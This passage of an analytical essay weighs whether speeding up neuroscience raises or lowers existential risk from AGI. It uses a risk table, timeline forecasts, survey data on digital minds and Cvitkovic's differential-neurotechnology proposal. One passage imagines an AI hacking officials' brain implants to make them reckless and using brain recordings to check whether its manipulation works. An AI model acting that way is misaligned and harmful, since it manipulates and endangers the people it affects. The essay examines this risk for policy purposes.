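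The other values below are illustrative. Protective technologies may help only if they are ready before AGI. If a working emulation would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, and each year gained raises the chance of having one in time by 0.1 points, R is −0.02. If training AI on brain recordings would cut the risk by one point, and each year gained raises the chance that the method is ready in time by one point, R is −0.01. Dangerous technologies add to the risk every year they exist. If mind reading helps dictators enough to add two points of risk per century, R is +0.02. If behaviour control adds one point per century, R is +0.01.

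| Route | Years sooner (T) | Change in risk per year sooner (R) | Effect on risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the brain's algorithms and hardware | 0.015 | +1 | +0.015 |
| Training AI on brain recordings | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Copying whole brains | 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.010 |
| Reading minds | 0.5 | +0.02 | +0.010 |
| Changing behaviour | 0.5 | +0.01 | +0.005 |
| Total | | | +0.015 |

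The extra research raises existential risk by 0.015 percentage points, or 15 chances in 100,000. Suppose instead that governments mainly use mind reading to verify treaties. If such treaties would cut the risk by four percentage points, and each year gained adds one percentage point to the chance that the mind-reading tests are ready before AGI, R for mind reading changes from +0.02 to −0.04. That row becomes −0.020 and the total becomes −0.015, so the research now lowers the risk. If neuroscience also supplies 10% of progress in AI instead of 3%, the first row grows to +0.050 and the total becomes positive again, at +0.020.

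A more elaborate model has the same weakness. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) compares the health and income that science brings with the danger that it will help someone engineer a pandemic. Its forecasts came from a tournament in which 170 people, about half of them specialists and half superforecasters (people with a good record on short-term questions), debated existential risks for dozens of hours. Clancy calculated that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, anyone who accepts the specialists' figures, and values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present human welfare, should not want science to go faster. On the superforecasters' figures, only someone who put an enormous value on the future would object to faster science.

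Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but their record on AI gives some reason for doubt. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. This does not make the superforecasters wrong about pandemics, but both questions require judging a technology with little history.

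Clancy's model also includes the ordinary benefits of research, which the table omits. Cvitkovic estimates that neurological and psychiatric disorders account for about 21% of the world's disease burden. A funder could reasonably accept a very small rise in existential risk for a good chance of curing some of them, although people who give great weight to future generations would accept less risk.

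### What makes the entries doubtful

The values of T depend on what would have happened without the extra money. If a rival laboratory would have made the same discovery six months later, a grant brings it forward by six months at most. Early research may be harder to replace than product development. The Transmitter's *Without monkeys, neuroscience has no future* argues that companies such as Neuralink and Synchron rely on primate data from publicly funded universities, and that companies seldom pay for research whose commercial value is still unclear. The article defends that public funding, but its account fits the long gap between the first implant experiments and the companies that now sell implants.

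Extra funding can speed up discoveries most in neglected subjects. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, notes that scientists have plenty of data on the hypothalamus circuits for hunger because they matter for obesity, but few have studied circuits with no such link to a common disease. Funding research on one of those less-studied circuits might bring knowledge forward by years, while the same sum spent on the cortex, which thousands of scientists already study, might bring it forward by days.

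The effects in the table also depend on the same research. Better electrodes would improve speech implants, mind reading and the data available for training AI, so a funder cannot support only the helpful effects. The effects also influence one another. If brain research brings AGI forward, it leaves less time to get an emulation or a treaty test ready, which reduces the benefits that the table lists separately.

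R depends on who uses the result. The forum post *Confusion about neuroscience/cognitive science as a danger* raises the worry that knowledge of the brain will help AI capabilities more than safety, because more people can apply it to capabilities. Control of a device can also change after it goes on sale. Cvitkovic imagines an implant that officials use to control their impulses. An AI system that hacked the implant could make them more reckless or vengeful during a crisis. Devices that only record would avoid most of this danger, though they could still show a manipulative AI whether its persuasion was working.

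Finally, progress in the formula is smooth, but some technologies have no effect until they pass a threshold. A leader who took a lie test twice a day to support a treaty would need a false alarm rate of about one in 7,000. If researchers started at 10% and halved the rate every five years, they would need about 47 years to reach that level. Bringing the research forward by six months would not help the treaty during those decades. A dictator can use an inaccurate test immediately, so early progress in mind reading may be harmful even if the finished technology would be beneficial.

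### If AGI arrives within a few years

The table assumes that AGI is far enough away for ten years of extra research to affect it. Recent forecasts make that doubtful. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

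The main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of this acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. A model that was so wrong in August could be wrong again, in either direction, but several simpler extrapolations also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

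The group's August forecasts show what a slower path might look like. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that by January 2030 a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and an 80% chance by January 2035. That left a 20% chance that even this degree of coding automation would take longer. Todd found that even AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, which is a reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously too.

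If AGI arrives two years after the extra funding begins, only $2 billion of the $10 billion will have been spent by then. This would buy 0.1 years of extra neuroscience and bring AGI forward by 0.003 years, or about a day. Even this overstates the effect, because it assumes that AI developers use each discovery as soon as scientists make it.

Medical devices and drugs are slower still. Surgeons first implanted deep brain stimulators in the late 1960s, but the treatment took about 40 years to become routine, including a long wait for American regulators to approve it. The antidepressant fluoxetine took 15 years to get from the laboratory to approval. Cvitkovic concludes from cases like these that it would be unprecedented for a neurotechnology to come into wide use within ten years of its first demonstration in people. A brain map needs no such approval, but the first complete map of a mouse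 brain is years away. A route that needs five to ten years could therefore come too late to affect the first AGI.

### How AI could speed up neuroscience

AI is already speeding up some of the slowest steps in brain research. Harvard Gazette's *Want to speed brain research?* (2026) describes SmartEM, a method in which a machine learning program guides an electron microscope while it scans. The microscope spends most of its time on important details, such as the places where neurons meet, which makes scanning about seven times faster. SmartEM also works on the ordinary single-beam microscopes that many universities own, whereas leading laboratories have relied on rare machines with up to 91 beams.

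AI is just as important after the scan. For the map of the male fly released in September 2026, a generative model filled in the tissue missing at the seams between slices, and another program traced the neurons. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that the reconstruction depended almost entirely on AI, although people still proofread the result.

In October 2026, OpenAI and its partners used thousands of AI agents to study how disrupting different genes affects mouse brain cells. Each agent examined one gene and searched the literature for explanations. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*, the agents finished in 32 minutes, while the team estimated that a person would need months or a year to do the same work. One result linked a gene for a rare brain disease to cholesterol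 production. Scientists still have to test these leads in the laboratory, which takes far longer.

Experiments on living animals limit how much time faster scanning and analysis can save. Suppose a project needs two years of scanning, one year of analysis and three years of animal experiments. If scanning became seven times faster and analysis instant, the project would still take about 3.3 years, down from six. Robots and better experimental design might shorten the experiments, but the animals would still need time to grow, learn and recover from surgery.

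Mind reading may benefit from advanced AI sooner than most other areas of neuroscience, because companies have already collected hundreds of thousands of hours of brain recordings. An AI as capable as the best scientists could search them for patterns people have missed, without new experiments. It could not recover information the sensors never picked up, and scalp sensors miss a lot. Emulation would take longer, since someone would have to scan a human brain. Still, both technologies might arrive a few years after AGI instead of several decades after, and whoever controlled the most capable AI would probably have them first.

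If AI made neuroscience ten times as fast, a half-year head start from research done now would shrink to about 18 days. Decisions about who may record from brains, keep the data and run decoders could last much longer.

### Forecasts of digital minds

Some of the first digital minds could be brain emulations. The survey in *Futures with Digital Minds* defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, whether it copies a brain or not. In February and March 2025, 67 experts in fields including AI, philosophy and forecasting estimated when one would exist. Their median probabilities were:

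| By the year | Probability that a digital mind exists |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The experts thought brain simulations were the most likely systems to be capable of experience in principle, but that the first digital minds would probably come from machine learning. So the 20% chance of digital minds by 2030 is mostly a forecast about machine learning, not emulation. Most of the experts (89%) thought digital minds of any kind were unlikely to arrive before AGI, partly because they expected AGI soon. If they are right, emulations will probably come too late to guide the transition to AGI.

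The organisers recruited many participants through groups that study digital minds, so the sample probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously. However, a larger survey of AI researchers also gave 2050 as the median date by which a digital mind was as likely as not to exist. The experts answered before the rapid progress of 2026, so they might now choose earlier dates for machine learning systems.

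Neuroscience might also help people decide which AI systems deserve protection, a benefit the table leaves out. The experts forecast that, within five years of the first digital mind, such minds might together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people, and that the public would underestimate that capacity. Cvitkovic suggests that researchers could use better brain measurements to test theories of consciousness and identify the activity that accompanies suffering. This knowledge would reduce existential risk only if mistreating digital minds could otherwise become permanent.

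### Which routes matter on which timeline

If AGI is only a few years away, the most important routes are those that can use existing data or need very few people. A company could discover a useful learning rule and put it into a model within months, although neuroscience has rarely helped AI that quickly. Cvitkovic argues that a brain scanner revealing one person's moral judgements could influence an AI that learned its values from that person, even if nobody else used the scanner. The failed attempt to improve language models with brain scans of people making moral judgements makes this less promising. Laws on brain data would also matter then, because AI could make that data much more revealing soon after AGI arrives.

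If AGI is decades away, nearly every route has time to affect the risk. Current AI methods would presumably have stalled, so ideas from the brain would be more valuable. Millions of people might have implants, and tests of sincerity might become good enough for treaties. The order of discoveries would also be important. Byrnes wants scientists to work out how the cortex learns as late as possible, mainly to leave more time for research on controlling AI. He considered whether changes in computer security or international relations might favour an earlier date, but found these considerations much weaker.

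In 2023, Byrnes thought it was not crazy to hope for a map of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and of a human brain in the 2030s. A software engineer at a connectomics laboratory replied that even mapping a whole mouse brain within about ten years was somewhat optimistic. Three years later, nobody has finished a mouse map, so Byrnes's plan depends heavily on the longer timeline.

Even if AGI is probably near, the chance that it is far off can account for much of the total. Suppose the extra research raises existential risk by 0.003 points if AGI is near and by 0.015 points if it is far off. If there is an 80% chance that AGI is near, the near case contributes 0.8 × 0.003 = 0.0024 points and the far case contributes 0.2 × 0.015 = 0.0030 points. Someone fairly confident in short timelines would therefore still need to consider brain-like AI and permanent dictatorship when deciding what research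 to support.

### Cvitkovic's proposal

In a 2022 proposal, Cvitkovic calls for differential neurotechnology development, which would bring forward the tools that do the most good or reduce risk. Cvitkovic estimates that about $4 billion of the $20 billion spent each year goes to non-drug technologies for the brain and spinal cord, such as implants and scanners. The total could be anywhere from $15 billion to $25 billion, and the non-drug share from $2 billion to $6 billion. Almost none of this money is spent with the stated aim of changing the order in which technologies are invented. Neuralink was the only clear exception, because the company hoped to make AI less dangerous by merging people with it.

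The proposal includes several things a philanthropist could fund:

- Forecasts, and studies of which neurotechnologies would reduce risk most cheaply, for less than $100,000 at first.
- Open-source software for brain devices, and help with recruiting volunteers for trials, for anything from tens of thousands to millions of dollars.
- A patent pool, in which inventors would license their patents together, for less than $100,000 to set up.
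- New companies or temporary research organisations that would build beneficial devices. Three such teams were ready to start and needed tens of millions of dollars over about five years.

These sums are tiny compared with the whole field. A programme costing $10 million a year would add only 0.25% to the $4 billion. It could still have a large effect if it paid for something nobody else would, or gave its owners some control over an essential technique. Cvitkovic thinks that patents provide more control in neurotechnology than in AI, and that large companies have sometimes bought rivals' patents to shelve them.

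Many of the hoped-for benefits concern AI. Scanners might provide better data on what people value. Companies that sell AI chips could require buyers to prove, under a reliable lie detector, that they did not intend to build a dangerous system. Brain devices might also help people reason better. McAleese notes that smarter people could speed up both AI and AI safety, but thinks safety might gain more because it depends more on foresight and less on trial and error.

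Cvitkovic estimated that neurotechnologies then in clinical trials would take one to five decades to have large effects, with an average of 30 years. A determined effort might make some of them useful for AI safety in 10 to 20 years, between 2032 and 2042. Those dates seemed reasonable when many forecasters expected AGI around 2040, but Lifland and colleagues now expect it well before then. Unless AI development slows sharply, or AI makes neurotechnology much faster to develop, the proposal's medical benefits are a better reason to fund it than its contribution to the safety of the first AGI.

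One reader, who had worked on brain-computer interfaces before leaving the field, thought even the original dates were too optimistic. The tissue and bone around the brain blur signals from outside. Implants cause scar tissue, so the device needs a stronger signal, which causes more scarring. Drugs that suppress the immune system can prevent this, but few healthy people would take them just to use an implant. Cvitkovic replied that ultrasound and implants threaded through blood vessels avoid these problems, and that a device does not need many users to help with AI safety. The later trials of focused ultrasound support part of this reply, but they aimed to relieve pain and psychiatric symptoms, not to measure what someone values.

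### Steering research and containing the results

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the classic objection to this kind of plan in 1955. Clancy quotes his view that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought military secrecy worked for perhaps five years, and any attempt to divide a field into good and bad subjects would fail within ten years.

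Aravinthan Samuel, one of the developers of the SmartEM microscope, hopes it will make brain mapping possible in ordinary laboratories. A funder who wanted maps of the hypothalamus, to learn about human motives, would welcome that. But another laboratory could use the same microscope on the cortex to study how people learn, and the funder could not stop it. Benson-Tilsen's objection to emulation research, in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, also depends on work done for one purpose helping others pursue a different one.

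Clancy's answer to von Neumann is that delaying a dangerous technology by even five years might prevent most of the harm, if advanced AI is coming soon and could help defend against it. Short timelines therefore make leaks less of a problem for anyone trying to delay a technology, but they are bad for efforts to speed up a protective one, because a new device takes more than five years to develop.

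It is also hard to know how to direct the research. Cvitkovic admits that knowledge of the brain might speed up safe AI more than dangerous AI, but sees no clear way to be confident of that in advance. Byrnes, who supports brain mapping, says the most anyone can hope for is "to do better than chance". Doing better than chance would be worthwhile if the research were cheap and mistakes were easy to reverse, but nobody can withdraw a discovery once it is published.

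Funders have more control over products than over knowledge. They can support the recording-only headsets that Rafferty favours, software that keeps recordings on the user's device, and patent licences that forbid compulsory use. An authoritarian government could ignore all these measures within its borders, but they would be more effective against companies that want to sell in countries where courts enforce patents.
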